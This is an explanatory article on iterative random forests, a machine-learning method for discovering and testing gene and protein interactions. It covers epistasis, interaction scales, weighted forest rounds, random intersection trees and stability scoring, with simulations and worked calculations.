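# Iterative random forests and the discovery and laboratory testing of gene interactions

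## Gene interactions, decision trees and the idea of stability

Iterative random forests (iRF) are a family of machine-learning algorithms that search biological data for groups of genes, proteins or DNA variants that act together. Bin Yu's group at the University of California, Berkeley, developed them with collaborators. Basu, Brown and colleagues (2018) published the first version in *Iterative random forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions*. The method trains a random forest, a standard prediction algorithm, and then extracts the combinations of inputs on which the forest's predictions repeatedly depend.

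### Proteins, enhancers and variants

Almost all cells in a body carry the same genes, but they differ because different genes are active in them. Transcription factors control much of this activity. They are proteins that attach to DNA at particular places and raise or lower the activity of genes. Many attach at enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity when the right proteins, usually several at once, are attached. In the early fruit fly embryo, about 40 transcription factors lay out the body pattern, and each enhancer responds to a combination of them.

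The standard way to find out where a protein binds to DNA is a ChIP assay (chromatin immunoprecipitation). The experimenter uses an antibody to pull one chosen protein out of the cells together with the DNA attached to it, and then identifies the DNA. ChIP-seq identifies the DNA by sequencing it, which produces a map of how strongly the protein binds along the whole genome. The same assay can map histone marks, which are chemical tags on the proteins that DNA winds around. Basu and colleagues point out that transcription factors work together, but each assay covers a single target. Researchers must therefore infer which factors cooperate from separate maps. In machine learning terms, each map supplies one feature, meaning one measured input to a model.

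Human genetics has a similar problem, but its features are single-nucleotide variants (SNVs), which are one-letter differences in DNA between people. Geneticists call the common ones SNPs. A genome-wide association study (GWAS) measures hundreds of thousands of variants or more in many people and tests each one separately for association with a trait. The usual next step, as Mackay and Moore (2014) describe in *Why epistasis is important for tackling complex human disease genetics*, is to add up the effects as though each variant worked independently. Most variants that GWAS link to complex diseases lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes. *Evaluation of epistasis detection methods for quantitative phenotypes* suggests that these variants therefore act through regulation, where combinations matter.

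A variant that passes the test may not be the one that affects the trait. People inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so nearby variants are correlated. Geneticists call this correlation linkage disequilibrium (LD) and measure it by r squared, which runs from 0 (no correlation) to 1 (each variant predicts the other perfectly). A GWAS therefore identifies a region of the genome, or locus, more reliably than it identifies the variant responsible.

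LD can also make interactions appear where none exist. Suppose a third, unmeasured variant raises the trait on its own and occurs mostly in people who carry both variant 1 and variant 2. In a model that contains only variants 1 and 2, the third variant's effect will appear as an interaction between them. Ignatieva and Ferreira (2025) describe a well-known case in *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies*. Hemani and colleagues reported 30 interactions affecting the activity of 19 human genes, and the interactions replicated in two outside datasets. Wood and colleagues then analysed whole-genome sequences, added the single most strongly associated variant to each model, and found that none of the 30 remained significant. Hemani and colleagues' paper has since been retracted.

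### What counts as an interaction

An interaction is a set of features whose joint effect on an outcome is not the sum of their separate effects. Its order is the number of features in the set, so a pair is an order-2 interaction. Geneticists usually call interactions epistasis, a word that has had two meanings for about a century. *How to increase our belief in discovered statistical interactions* traces one to William Bateson, who used the word for a gene at one locus suppressing the expression of a gene at another, and the other to Ronald Fisher, who used it for a deviation from additivity in the effects of variants on a trait.

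Bateson's idea led to the concept of biological epistasis, in which the effect of one gene in a cell or organism depends on the state of another. Fisher's idea is statistical epistasis, a departure from additivity between variants, measured in a population. Biological epistasis can exist without statistical epistasis. If everyone carries the same version of a gene, no population study can detect its interactions, however strong they are in every cell. Interactions between rare variants are also harder to detect, because few people carry the combination. Two independent variants that each occur on 10% of chromosomes occur together on only 1%, so Ignatieva and Ferreira stress that interactions can be strong and widespread in cells and still account for very little of the variation between people.

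Statistical epistasis also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose that a disease affects 1% of people with neither of two variants, 2% of people with variant A only, 3% of people with variant B only and 6% of people with both. On an additive scale, A adds one percentage point to the baseline risk and B adds two, so the expected risk for people with both is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4%. The actual risk is two points higher, which counts as an interaction. On a multiplicative scale, A doubles the baseline risk and B triples it, so the expected risk is 1% × 2 × 3 = 6%, which matches the actual risk and means there is no interaction.

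In data on lung cancer among people exposed to smoking, asbestos or both, the two scales show interactions in opposite directions (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014, *A Tutorial on Interaction*).

| | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Additive expectation | Multiplicative expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variants A and B (invented) | 1% | 2% | 3% | 6% | 4% | 6% |
| Smoking and asbestos | 0.11% | 0.95% | 0.67% | 4.50% | 1.51% | 5.79% |

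Smoking and asbestos together do far more harm than the sum of their separate effects, but somewhat less than the product. Whenever two factors both have an effect, they must interact on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. Let *p*₀₀ be the baseline risk, *p*₁₀ and *p*₀₁ the risks with one factor, and *p*₁₁ the risk with both. No additive interaction means *p*₁₁ = *p*₁₀ + *p*₀₁ − *p*₀₀, and no multiplicative interaction means *p*₁₁*p*₀₀ = *p*₁₀*p*₀₁. Together the two equations imply (*p*₁₀ − *p*₀₀)(*p*₀₁ − *p*₀₀) = 0, so at least one factor has no effect. A reader told only that two genes "interact", with no scale given, therefore learns little more than that both matter.

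The issue matters in practice with large datasets. In *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) studied 32 traits in the UK Biobank, a health database of British volunteers, to see whether polygenic scores, which sum the effects of many variants, work differently in men and women. Of 188 significant interactions between score and sex, 46% lost significance after some power transformation of the trait, and 23% after taking logarithms. For height, the interaction had a p-value of 2 × 10⁻²⁹ in centimetres and 0.09 in log-centimetres. Some interactions survive any such change, for instance when a variant raises a trait in one group and lowers it in another. Costantino and colleagues expect the problem to be smaller for pairs of ordinary variants, whose effects are typically weak, and larger for variants with big effects.

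### A tree for one toy rule

A decision tree predicts an outcome by testing one feature at a time. Suppose an experimenter has measured how strongly A, B and several other factors bind to each of 400 DNA segments, and a segment is active exactly when A and B both bind it strongly. If A and B each bind half of the segments strongly, independently of each other, then both bind strongly to 100 segments, which are the active ones.

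The tree-growing algorithm starts with all 400 segments at the root. It tries features and thresholds and keeps the split that best separates active from inactive segments. The Gini index is a common measure of how mixed a group is. *Gene selection with guided regularized random forest* (2012) gives it as the sum over classes of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the class in the group. At the root a quarter of the segments are active, so the index is 2 × ¼ × ¾ = 0.375. Splitting on A gives 200 segments with weak A, all inactive, and 200 with strong A, half of them active. The index is 0 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. Their average is 0.25, so the split lowers the index by 0.125. A split on B then separates the active and inactive segments in the strong-A group perfectly, and the tree stops growing. Each final group is called a leaf.

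A decision path is the sequence of splits that an observation passes through from root to leaf. Every active segment in this tree has the path "A strong, then B strong". A segment with weak A reaches its leaf after one split, so B never appears on its path. The rule "A and B" therefore appears in the model as a set of two features on the paths that end in activity, even though the algorithm was not set to look for pairs.

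Trees can also miss a rule. If a segment were active when exactly one of the two factors bound it strongly, half of the strong-A segments and half of the weak-A segments would be active. A first split on A would then not reduce the mixing, and neither would a first split on B.

Single trees are unstable and often inaccurate. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, combined many trees and made them differ in two ways. Each tree grows on a bootstrap sample, a random sample of the same size as the original data, drawn with replacement, so some observations appear several times and about a third never appear. At each node, the algorithm considers only a few randomly chosen features. The forest predicts the class that most of its trees choose. Breiman showed that the forest's error has an upper limit that falls as the individual trees become more accurate and less correlated with one another. Choosing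 features at random lowers the correlation. On a task of recognising 26 letters, individual trees misclassified 19.8% of cases and the forest 3.5%.

Gini importance measures how much a feature contributes to a forest. Each split on the feature reduces mixing by some amount, which is weighted by the share of observations that reach that split. These weighted reductions are summed within each tree and averaged over trees. In the toy tree, A has an importance of 0.125. B has an importance of 0.25, because its split reduces the index by 0.5 for half of the segments. The two values are reversed in a tree that begins with B, so A and B each average about 0.19 across a large forest.

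However, a feature can have high importance without a real association with the outcome. In *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, a paper from Yu's group, Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied features unrelated to the outcome. A tree that keeps splitting until every leaf is pure must remove all of the initial mixing, whatever its features. If every feature were noise, such a tree would still divide the same total of 0.375 among them. Li and colleagues proved that this false importance can grow as leaves get smaller, so deep trees are the worst case. The result is directly relevant to iRF, which grows its trees to purity and uses Gini importance to decide which features to favour.

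### The size of the search

Testing every combination of features directly becomes impractical as the combinations get larger. Among 270 features, roughly the scale of the human data that Basu and colleagues analysed, there are 36,315 pairs and about 3.2 million triples, which a computer can handle. But there are about 5.1 × 10¹¹ sets of six, more than the 10¹¹ that Basu and colleagues cite, and testing them at a thousand a second would take sixteen years. The statistical problem is worse. If no set had any effect, a 5% significance threshold would let through some 25 billion of them, and a threshold strict enough to prevent this would discard most real interactions. In genetic studies, even pairs can be this numerous, since the 530,000 variants in Hemani and colleagues' data form 1.4 × 10¹¹ pairs.

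Most methods therefore limit the order of the interactions they search for. *Considerations in the search for epistasis* (Balvert, Cooper-Knock and colleagues, 2024), a review from a workshop of 41 specialists, reports that many tools consider only pairs and that exhaustive ones often stop at four. Forests avoid the enumeration because each split considers one feature at a time, and a longer combination builds up only along paths where earlier splits have already improved the prediction. However, the review lists two assumptions that random forests make. Interacting variants must be independent of each other, which LD violates, and a combination of decision trees must be able to describe the interaction.

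### Prediction and stability

In *Veridical Data Science*, Yu and Kumbier (2019) require a model to predict well before anyone interprets it. In this "reality check", the analyst measures each model's error, preferably on data held out from training, and drops every model that fails a chosen threshold. Yu and Kumbier reason that if a model cannot predict new observations, there are no grounds for believing that its internal structure reflects anything outside it. The threshold is a judgement call, and could be an accepted baseline in the field or closeness to the best available model. They ask analysts to write down their choice and defend it.

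Many different models can predict about equally well, so accurate prediction is not enough to justify interpreting any one of them. *Stability* (Yu, 2013) describes this problem in brain-scan research, where Yu's group predicted brain activity from features of the films that people were watching. The group used a regression method that keeps only some of the features. The predictions were good, but the selection of features was too unstable to interpret. Adding a stability criterion to the selection cut the number of features by 60% across more than 2,000 small regions of the brain and reduced predictive performance by 1.3%.

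From this and other cases Yu argued for what is now called the stability principle, that a statistical conclusion should hold up under reasonable perturbations of the data and of the method. Yu's example is the length of a scanning session. Whether it lasts two hours or ten minutes less is arbitrary, so a scientific conclusion should not depend on it. Bootstrap samples are a convenient way to perturb the data, and iRF scores each interaction by the share of samples in which it reappears. Bootstrapping suits data whose observations are roughly independent. Unrelated people in a biobank are close to independent, but neighbouring segments of one genome may not be.

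Stability protects against chance findings, but not against errors that every sample shares. For example, the false interactions that Hemani and colleagues reported had replicated in two other datasets because the correlations behind them were present there too.

### Claims about models, data and cells

Suppose that a forest predicts enhancer activity well, and that factors A and B appear together on its decision paths in nearly every bootstrap sample. This directly shows only that the forest uses A and B together. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) uses the term descriptive accuracy for how well an interpretation captures the relationships a model has learned, which is separate from predictive accuracy.

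Two features can share a decision path without interacting in the population's data. Suppose 10% of segments are active when neither factor A nor factor B binds strongly, 40% when only one does, and 70% when both do. The additive expectation for both is 40 + 40 − 10 = 70%, so there is no interaction on that scale. A tree would still split on A and then on B, because each split better separates active from inactive segments, and both features would appear on the path to the most active group. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that the first version of iRF does not distinguish additive from non-additive rules. Showing an interaction in the data requires a separate comparison of the joint effect with the additive expectation, on a stated scale and preferably on observations that were not used to train the forest.

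Neither result establishes that the effect of A in a living cell depends on B. Both proteins might collect wherever DNA is accessible, while an unmeasured third protein causes the activation. Testing this requires an intervention such as knockdown, which lowers a gene's activity in cells, often with small interfering RNA (siRNA). Yu's group and its collaborators later did this in human heart cells. Such an experiment needs control cells, cells with A lowered, cells with B lowered and cells with both lowered, and the experimenter still has to choose the scale on which to add up the effects.

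## Growing the forest in weighted rounds

The toy tree put A and B on the same decision path because the algorithm compared every feature at every split. A random forest compares only a few randomly chosen candidates at each split, and in genomic data most features are unrelated to the outcome. Suppose that 4 of 2,500 features matter and the forest draws 50 candidates per split. At about 92% of splits, none of the four is drawn, so the tree has to split on an irrelevant feature. As a result, the relevant features seldom appear on the same path. The first step of iRF reduces this problem by growing the forest several times and drawing the features that mattered in one forest more often in the next.

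### How the weights work

Let *p* be the number of features and *w* a list of *p* non-negative weights, one per feature. RF(*w*) denotes a random forest that draws the candidate features for each split with probability proportional to their weights. Breiman's original forest gives every feature the same weight, so it is RF(1/*p*, …, 1/*p*). The weights affect only the draw, and each tree still chooses the split among the candidates that reduces the mixing most.

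Amaratunga and colleagues proposed weighted draws in 2008 under the name "enriched random forests". According to *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021), they wanted to avoid splits at which every candidate is irrelevant. iRF repeats the weighting over several rounds. Round 1 grows an ordinary forest and records the Gini importance of each feature, *v*⁽¹⁾. Round 2 uses these importances as its weights, and in general *w*⁽ᵏ⁾ = *v*⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, up to a chosen number of rounds *K*. *Refining interaction search through signed iterative Random Forests* (Kumbier, Basu and colleagues, 2018) kept this step unchanged in the later, signed version of the method.

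A feature drops out only if its importance is exactly zero, so one with low importance in round 1 can still enter a path later. Basu and colleagues call this "soft dimension reduction". An earlier method for gene-activity data, by Anaissi and colleagues, also grew forests repeatedly but used a hard cut-off to select features.

iRF computes the weights on the full training data. When it later regrows the last forest on bootstrap samples to measure stability, it reuses the same weights. If a feature gained a high weight through a chance association in the full data, it therefore keeps that advantage in every bootstrap sample.

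Weighting can make a tree much more likely to use the features that matter together. Suppose there are 50 features, of which only A and B matter, and the forest draws one candidate per split, so the draw alone decides which feature the tree uses. The chance that the first two splits on a path use both A and B is 2 × (1/50)² = 0.0008, where the factor of 2 covers the two possible orders. In a forest of 500 trees, an observation would pass through such a pair of splits in 0.4 trees on average. If A and B each carry a weight of 0.2 after round 1, and the other 48 features share the remaining 0.6, the chance rises to 2 × 0.2² = 0.08, or an average of 40 trees out of 500.

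The gain is larger for larger sets. With four relevant features at a weight of 0.2 each, the chance that the first four splits use all of them rises from about 0.000004 to 0.038, roughly ten thousand times as high. Real forests draw several candidate features at each split and choose the best, so they select relevant features more often than this calculation implies, even without weights.

By default, iRF grows 500 trees per forest, draws √*p* of the *p* features as candidates at each split (7 for 50 features, 50 for 2,500) and lets each tree grow until its leaves are pure. Basu and colleagues do not tune tree depth, because a path cannot contain more features than it has splits. Trees are typically on the order of log₂ *n* splits deep for *n* observations, or about 12 for 5,000.

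Basu and colleagues varied the number of candidates on their human data, where the task was to predict how often cells include a given piece of a gene in the finished message. More candidates made the unweighted forest of round 1 more accurate but hardly affected the accuracy of later rounds. Their explanation is that many of the 270 features are irrelevant, and weighting makes the important ones more likely to be drawn without increasing the number of candidates.

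### Simulations with known rules

Nobody knows the full set of true interactions in real data, so Basu and colleagues tested the method on simulated data where they had chosen the rule. They drew independent features from a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but produces many extreme values, and labelled each observation positive or negative according to a few of the features. An AND rule makes an observation positive if all the features in the rule exceed a threshold, an OR rule if at least one does, and an XOR (exclusive or) rule if an odd number do. To imitate noise, they swapped the labels of a random share of the observations.

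A set of features counted as recovered if it, or a larger set containing it, appeared in at least one bootstrap sample. Even by this lenient criterion, the unweighted forest never recovered a complete four-feature rule.

The table gives the designs and results. The fifth column, calculated from the thresholds, gives the separate effect of one feature in the rule. This is the difference in the share of positives between observations above and below that feature's threshold, before any swapping.

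| Rule | Features | Training observations | Labels swapped | Separate effect of one member | Round 1 | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND of 4 | 50 | 100–500 | 20% | 42 points | Never the full rule | Full rule is the most stable set of four in rounds 4 and 5, given enough data |
| OR of 4 | 50 | 100–500 | 20% | 74 points | Never the full rule | As for AND |
| XOR of 4 | 50 | 200–1,000 | 20% | 12.5 points | Never the full rule | As for AND |
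| XOR of 8 | 100 | 5,000 | 10–20% | 8.6 points | Nothing larger than a pair at 15% or 20% | Full rule easily at 10%, much weaker recovery at 20% |
| AND of 4 | 1,000 or 2,500 | 500 | 20% | 42 points | Never more than a pair | Full rule is often the most stable set after round 3 |
| AND of 4 | 1,000 or 2,500 | 500 | 30% | 42 points | Never more than a pair | Gradual improvement, no perfect recovery |

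The runs with 1,000 and 2,500 features come closest to genomics data, where features often outnumber observations. They are easier than they look because each feature in the AND rule has a large effect of its own, so round 1 has a signal to detect even when irrelevant features outnumber relevant ones by hundreds to one.

A tree can miss an XOR rule altogether, so Basu and colleagues chose the threshold to prevent this. In the four-feature rule, each feature exceeds the threshold of 1 only a quarter of the time, and this imbalance gives each feature a small effect on its own. About 56% of observations are positive when a given feature is above the threshold and 44% when it is below. Once a path has split on one feature, the difference that each remaining feature makes doubles to 25 points. It rises to 50 points after splits on two features and 100 after three. Each correct split therefore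 makes the next one easier if the next feature is among the candidates, which the weights make more likely.

Basu and colleagues checked this account on the eight-feature XOR rule by recording how deep in the trees each feature first appeared. In later rounds, the rule's features appeared nearer the root than irrelevant features with similar individual effects. This was also true of the rule's features with weak individual effects, although those with stronger effects still appeared first. The gap between the weights of relevant and irrelevant features also grew over several rounds, more slowly when there was more noise, and iRF recovered the full rule only where the weights of the two groups had clearly separated.

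### Interactions without separate effects

If the XOR threshold were 0 instead of 1, each feature would exceed it half the time and would have no effect on its own. The differences along a path would be 0, 0, 0 and then 100 points, so a tree would have to split on three of the four members by chance before the fourth looked useful.

Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, proved how severe this is for trees that choose each split by looking at one feature at a time, as the standard algorithm does. In their setup, the outcome is an XOR of two of *d* independent features, each of which takes two values equally often. The probability that a given observation's path ever splits on either relevant feature is at most 2(log₂ *n* + 2)/(*d* − 1). This gives a limit of 2.9% with 1,000 features and 5,000 observations,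 and 0.9% with 2,500 features and 500 observations. To learn the rule, a tree needs a number of observations that grows exponentially with the number of features. The same holds for forests built from such trees, even when the data contain no noise.

The data do contain the information, however. Tan and colleagues also showed that a procedure that could compare all possible trees at once would need a number of observations that grows only with the logarithm of *d*. Such a search is too slow to run, so forests build trees one split at a time.

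Trees can find an interaction even if some of its members have no separate effect. Tan and colleagues give the example *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, where each feature is +1 or −1. Only *x*₁ and *x*₂ have effects on their own, but once a path has split on both, the effect of *x*₃ becomes visible. In general, trees can learn a rule efficiently if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new feature, apart from special cases in which effects cancel exactly.

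Exact cancellation is probably rare in biology, but weak separate effects are common, and they cause a milder version of the same problem. If the first term in the example is *αx*₁ with a small *α*, the tree's error stays large until there are on the order of 1/*α*² observations. Halving the separate effect therefore quadruples the data needed.

The proof covers round 1 of iRF, since that round is an ordinary forest. It does not cover the weighted rounds, but their weights come from round 1. If the trees of round 1 seldom split on the two features, those features are unlikely to get much weight in round 2. Basu and colleagues expect iRF to do worse when features far outnumber observations and no feature in the interaction has an effect on its own. When features are few and observations many, deep trees may split on the right features by accident, and the limit on the probability becomes too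 loose to rule this out.

Forests can fail with few features too. In *Hidden Variables unseen by Random Forests*, Blum, Hiabu and colleagues (2024) simulated an outcome with six features, two of which mattered only through their product while the other four had additive effects. With 500 observations, a tuned random forest had a mean squared error of 0.51, compared with 1.03 for predicting the average. Interaction forests, which also consider splits on two features at once, reached 0.15. Even with a million observations, the ordinary forest had a larger error than interaction forests with 5,000. Changing the number of candidates per split did not solve the problem either.

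The trees choose an additive feature in nearly every comparison in these data, so they rarely split on the interacting pair. Blum and colleagues mention iRF as a related method but did not test it. iRF's weights would probably not help, because they would favour the four additive features.

### Competing rules, correlated features and many small effects

Each feature's importance is a single number summed over all observations, so iRF can overlook a rule that matters only for some of them. To test this, Basu and colleagues generated 5,000 observations, some from the eight-feature XOR rule and the rest from an AND rule on four other features, and swapped 10% of the labels. The table shows the separate effect of one feature from each rule, averaged over the whole dataset before any labels were swapped.

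| Share of data from the XOR rule | One XOR member | One AND member | What iRF recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 points | 13.6 points | The AND rule, in full from round 3 |
| 75% | 6.5 points | 6.8 points | Parts of both rules |
| 90% | 7.8 points | 2.7 points | The XOR rule |

The rule with the stronger separate effects gets most of the weight after round 1 and more in every later round. iRF missed the XOR rule even when half of the observations followed it. Enhancers could easily behave this way, with one group of DNA segments responding to one combination of proteins and a smaller group to another. Basu and colleagues suggest measuring importance for individual observations, an idea that Yu's group later used in its heart muscle study.

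Correlation between features causes a different error, in which an irrelevant feature replaces a relevant one. Basu and colleagues repeated the eight-feature XOR test with correlated features. In one design the correlation faded with the distance between features, and in the other the 100 features formed blocks of ten. At a correlation of 0.25 the results changed little. At 0.75 in the block design, iRF recovered the full rule only in round 5, along with many more false sets.

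Large sets are affected most because every member has to be right. If each relevant feature had a 10% chance of being replaced by a neighbour, a pair would be correct 81% of the time but a set of eight only 43% of the time. DNA variants are a harder test than these simulations because neighbouring variants often have correlations above 0.75 (an r squared of 0.56).

More rounds do not separate a responsible feature from one closely correlated with it, because both predict the outcome and gain weight. Basu and colleagues propose merging known groups of related features, such as repeated measurements of one protein, after growing the trees and before searching their paths. The result then identifies the group but not which member is responsible.

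All of these simulations are sparse, meaning that only a few features matter: 4 of 50, 8 or 12 of 100, 4 of 2,500. Basu and colleagues warn that weighting may reduce accuracy when many features matter. If 40 of 50 features each had a small effect, favouring the few that ranked highest in round 1 would keep the forest from using the rest. They did not simulate such a case, though it is realistic in human genetics, where many variants typically have small effects on a trait.

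### False interactions and the number of rounds

In the simulations with 50 features, weighting maintained or improved predictive accuracy on new observations, with the largest gain for the XOR rule. It also produced more false interactions, meaning sets that contain at least one irrelevant feature. The unweighted forest returned few large sets, true or false. Later rounds returned many large false sets, but most appeared in only a few bootstrap samples and ranked below the true sets. False pairs often became less prominent with more rounds.

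Basu and colleagues obtained a similar result with more realistic features. They used real protein-binding measurements for the fly DNA segments and labeled a segment positive if five transcription factors (Krüppel, Hunchback, Dichaete, Twist and Zelda) all bound it above set levels. They added noise either by swapping labels or by adding positives that a separate random forest had predicted from the real enhancer data. The second method makes the noise follow complicated rules. Accuracy was about the same in every round. With more than 400 training observations, the ranking of true above false interactions improved after round 1. False interactions involving many features were again common, but they scored lower than the true ones.

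Basu and colleagues choose *K* by fivefold cross-validation. They divide the training data into five parts, train on four, measure accuracy on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. This gave *K* = 5 for the fly data and *K* = 2 for the human data. Accuracy is a weak guide to interactions, because it often hardly changes between rounds while the recovered sets change a great deal. In the fly data, the forests from all five rounds had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.5 on held-out segments. This area measures how well a model ranks active segments above inactive ones.

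The *iRF* software package runs five rounds by default. A version of its code, *Iterative random forests (iRF)*, returns the forest from the round with the highest out-of-bag accuracy, which is measured for each tree on the observations left out of its bootstrap sample. Choosing the round this way has the same weakness as cross-validation. Basu and colleagues mention a variant of cross-validation that also considers the stability of the estimates, but they did not use it in their case studies. The choice of round can matter, since in some simulations with fly binding data the ranking of interactions improved sharply in round 2 and was worse again by round 5.

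## Finding feature sets that recur on decision paths

The weighted rounds put relevant features on the same decision paths more often, but they do not list the combinations. Counting every combination would take a lot of computation. In the fly data, 3,912 training segments and 500 trees give almost two million paths, and a path with 12 different features contains 4,083 subsets of two or more. The second step of iRF therefore uses a randomised search called random intersection trees (RIT). The third step repeats the search on bootstrap samples and counts how often it finds each set.

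### Random intersection trees

Shah and Meinshausen (2013), in *Random Intersection Trees*, developed RIT for data in which every feature is either active or inactive, so each observation can be represented by the set of its active features. In one example, the observations are news articles, the classes are topics, and each article's active features are the word stems that occur in it.

The prevalence of a set *S* in a class is the share of observations in that class whose feature set contains all of *S*. RIT looks for sets that are common in one class and rare in the other, meaning that their prevalence is at least θ₁ in the class of interest and at most a lower threshold, θ₀, in the other class. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.1, a pair of word stems would qualify if they occur together in at least half of the articles on a topic and in at most a tenth of the rest.

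RIT starts with a large set of features and removes some of them, whereas most methods build interactions up from single features. If three randomly drawn active DNA segments have the feature sets {A, B, C, F}, {A, B, D} and {A, B, C, E}, their intersection is {A, B}. A set with high prevalence tends to remain after several draws, while features that happened to be active in one observation drop out.

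RIT arranges the draws in a tree:

1. Draw a random observation from the class of interest and put its feature set at the root.
2. Give the root a fixed number of children. For each child, draw another random observation and keep only the features that it shares with the parent's set.
3. Repeat step 2 for each new node until the tree reaches a chosen depth *D*.
4. Return the sets at the deepest level.

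The algorithm grows *M* such trees and pools their results. The tree structure reduces computation because branches share the intersections above them. The sets also shrink fast, so later intersections are quick to compute. For example, a feature active in 10% of observations survives three draws with probability 1 in 1,000.

Because RIT starts from large sets, it can find interactions whose members have no effect individually. Shah and Meinshausen give an example in which two features are each equally common in both classes, but in class 1 they are always active together. If each is active 30% of the time, the pair has a prevalence of 0.3 in class 1 and 0.09 in class 0. A decision tree has no useful first split because neither feature alone separates the classes. RIT can still find the pair because its chance of surviving the intersections depends only on its prevalence.

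The computation the search needs also depends on the set's prevalence and not directly on its size. If the remaining features are independent of the set, it grows roughly as *p*^τ, where τ = log θ₁ / log δ and δ is the frequency of the most common feature. For δ = 0.3 and a prevalence of 0.1, τ is 1.9 whether the set has three members or six. Testing every set of size *s*, by contrast, takes on the order of *p*ˢ steps.

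Shah and Meinshausen tried RIT on the final positions of tic-tac-toe games, where a player wins by filling one of eight lines and the winner is hard to predict from any single square. They added 100 irrelevant features to the 18 real ones. All 16 winning patterns, eight for each player, were among the 40 sets that RIT selected most often. A simple classifier built from the selected sets made no errors even with 400 irrelevant features, while a random forest began to make errors once about 100 were added.

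### Turning paths into sets

Protein binding varies continuously, so RIT cannot work on it directly. Shah and Meinshausen suggest cutting each measurement at several thresholds. Basu and colleagues instead use the forest's own splits and call the result generalised RIT. For every observation and every tree, they record the set of distinct features on the observation's decision path and the class that its leaf predicts. With *n* observations and *T* trees, this gives *n* × *T* pairs, and RIT treats each pair as an observation.

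A feature now counts as active if the path uses it, whether its value is high or low. In the toy tree that splits on A and then on B, all 100 active segments have the set {A, B}, so its prevalence among them is 1. Among the 300 inactive segments, the 200 with weak A have the set {A}, but the 100 with strong A and weak B also have {A, B}. The prevalence of {A, B} among inactive segments is therefore 1/3, although none of them binds both factors strongly. Kumbier and colleagues later removed this ambiguity by recording the direction of each split.

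The class in each pair is the one the leaf predicts, which may differ from the observation's true class. Prevalence in iRF therefore describes the forest, and it is informative about enhancers only to the extent that the forest predicts them well. For a continuous outcome, the search can use the leaves whose predictions fall in a chosen range.

Because each observation contributes its own path, a leaf that holds 50 observations counts 50 times as much as a leaf that holds one. This limits the influence of the tiny leaves that deep trees create for single mislabelled observations. *The R package iRF*, the developers' guide to the software, describes a later version that weights each leaf by its size times its precision.

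The pseudocode of Basu and colleagues puts the pieces together as follows:

1. Grow *K* weighted forests on the full training data and keep the weights *w*⁽ᴷ⁾ of the last one.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of the training data.
3. Grow a new forest on this sample with the weights *w*⁽ᴷ⁾.
4. Record the feature set and the leaf's prediction for each observation in the sample and each tree.
5. Run RIT on the pairs whose prediction is the class of interest, and store every set that it returns.
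6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for *B* bootstrap samples, and calculate for each set the share of samples in which RIT returned it.

The main text also describes comparing each set's prevalence between the two classes, but the pseudocode omits this step. Without it, the returned sets can include a feature that nearly every tree uses near the root, even if that feature is equally common on paths to both classes.

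Relying on a forest also weakens RIT's ability to find interacting pairs of features that have no separate effects. RIT can find such pairs in raw data, but iRF applies it to decision paths, and Tan and colleagues proved that ordinary trees rarely split on these pairs when there are many features. Shah and Meinshausen had raised the same objection to earlier methods that simplify the rules of a tree ensemble, since the rules can't include a split that the trees missed.

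### How common a set has to be

If a set of features lies on 60% of the paths that predict the class of interest, it lies on all of five randomly drawn paths with probability 0.6⁵ = 0.078. If it lies on 20% of them, the probability is 0.2⁵ = 0.0003. Counting one sequence of five draws in each of 500 trees, the first set would lie on all five paths in about 39 trees on average, and the second in 0.16.

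The full search gives the rarer set a better chance of being recovered. Basu and colleagues use 500 intersection trees of depth 5 with two children per node. Each set at the deepest level is an intersection of six observations, including the root, but each tree has 32 such sets. Let θ be the prevalence of *S*, and let *s*(*d*) be the probability that *S*, if present at a node, is still present in at least one set *d* levels below. Then *s*(0) = 1 and *s*(*d*) = 1 − (1 − θ*s*(*d* − 1))². The probability that one tree returns *S*, possibly with other features, is θ*s*(5). The probability that at least one of 500 trees does so is 1 − (1 − θ*s*(5))⁵⁰⁰.

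| Prevalence | Probability of surviving five draws | Expected survivals, one line in each of 500 trees | Probability that the full search returns a set containing *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.00001 | 0.005 | 1.5% |
| 0.15 | 0.00008 | 0.04 | 15% |
| 0.20 | 0.0003 | 0.16 | 58% |
| 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 95% |
| 0.30 | 0.002 | 1.2 | over 99.9% |
| 0.60 | 0.078 | 39 | practically 100% |

With these settings, iRF has a soft cut-off at a prevalence of about 0.2, so it will usually miss a rule that governs only a tenth of the active enhancers, unless the rule's features also lie on the paths of other enhancers. This adds to the earlier problem that the weights favour the rule with the strongest separate effects.

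The prevalence at which a set has an even chance of recovery depends on the settings. By the same calculation, it is 0.19 with the default settings, 0.33 with one child per node and 0.12 with a depth of 3. Basu and colleagues varied the number of trees, the number of children and the depth on both the fly and the human data. The stability scores were highly correlated between settings, and the most stable interactions stayed the same. The largest differences fit the calculation. Some sets that were highly stable with more children were less stable with one, and some that were highly stable at depth 3 were less stable at greater depths.

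A returned set often contains extra features along with the interaction itself. Suppose A and B interact, and feature C lies on 90% of the paths that contain both. If A and B remain after six draws, C will also remain 53% of the time (0.9⁶). More draws remove more of these extra features, but also remove rarer interactions. Features that iRF weights heavily lie on many paths and are the most likely to be included this way, which helps explain why later rounds of the simulations returned so many large false sets.

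### The stability score

A set's stability score is the fraction of bootstrap samples in which RIT returns it. A set that RIT returns in 21 of 30 samples has a score of 0.7. Only the exact set counts, so a sample in which RIT returns {A, B, C} but not {A, B} does not add to the score of {A, B}.

iRF bootstraps twice. As in any random forest, each tree grows on its own bootstrap sample, but here that sample comes from data that iRF has already resampled. Each tree therefore trains on about 47% of the original observations, compared with 63% in an ordinary forest. The resampling within a forest gives every observation several different paths. The outer resampling shows whether the same sets would have emerged from slightly different data.

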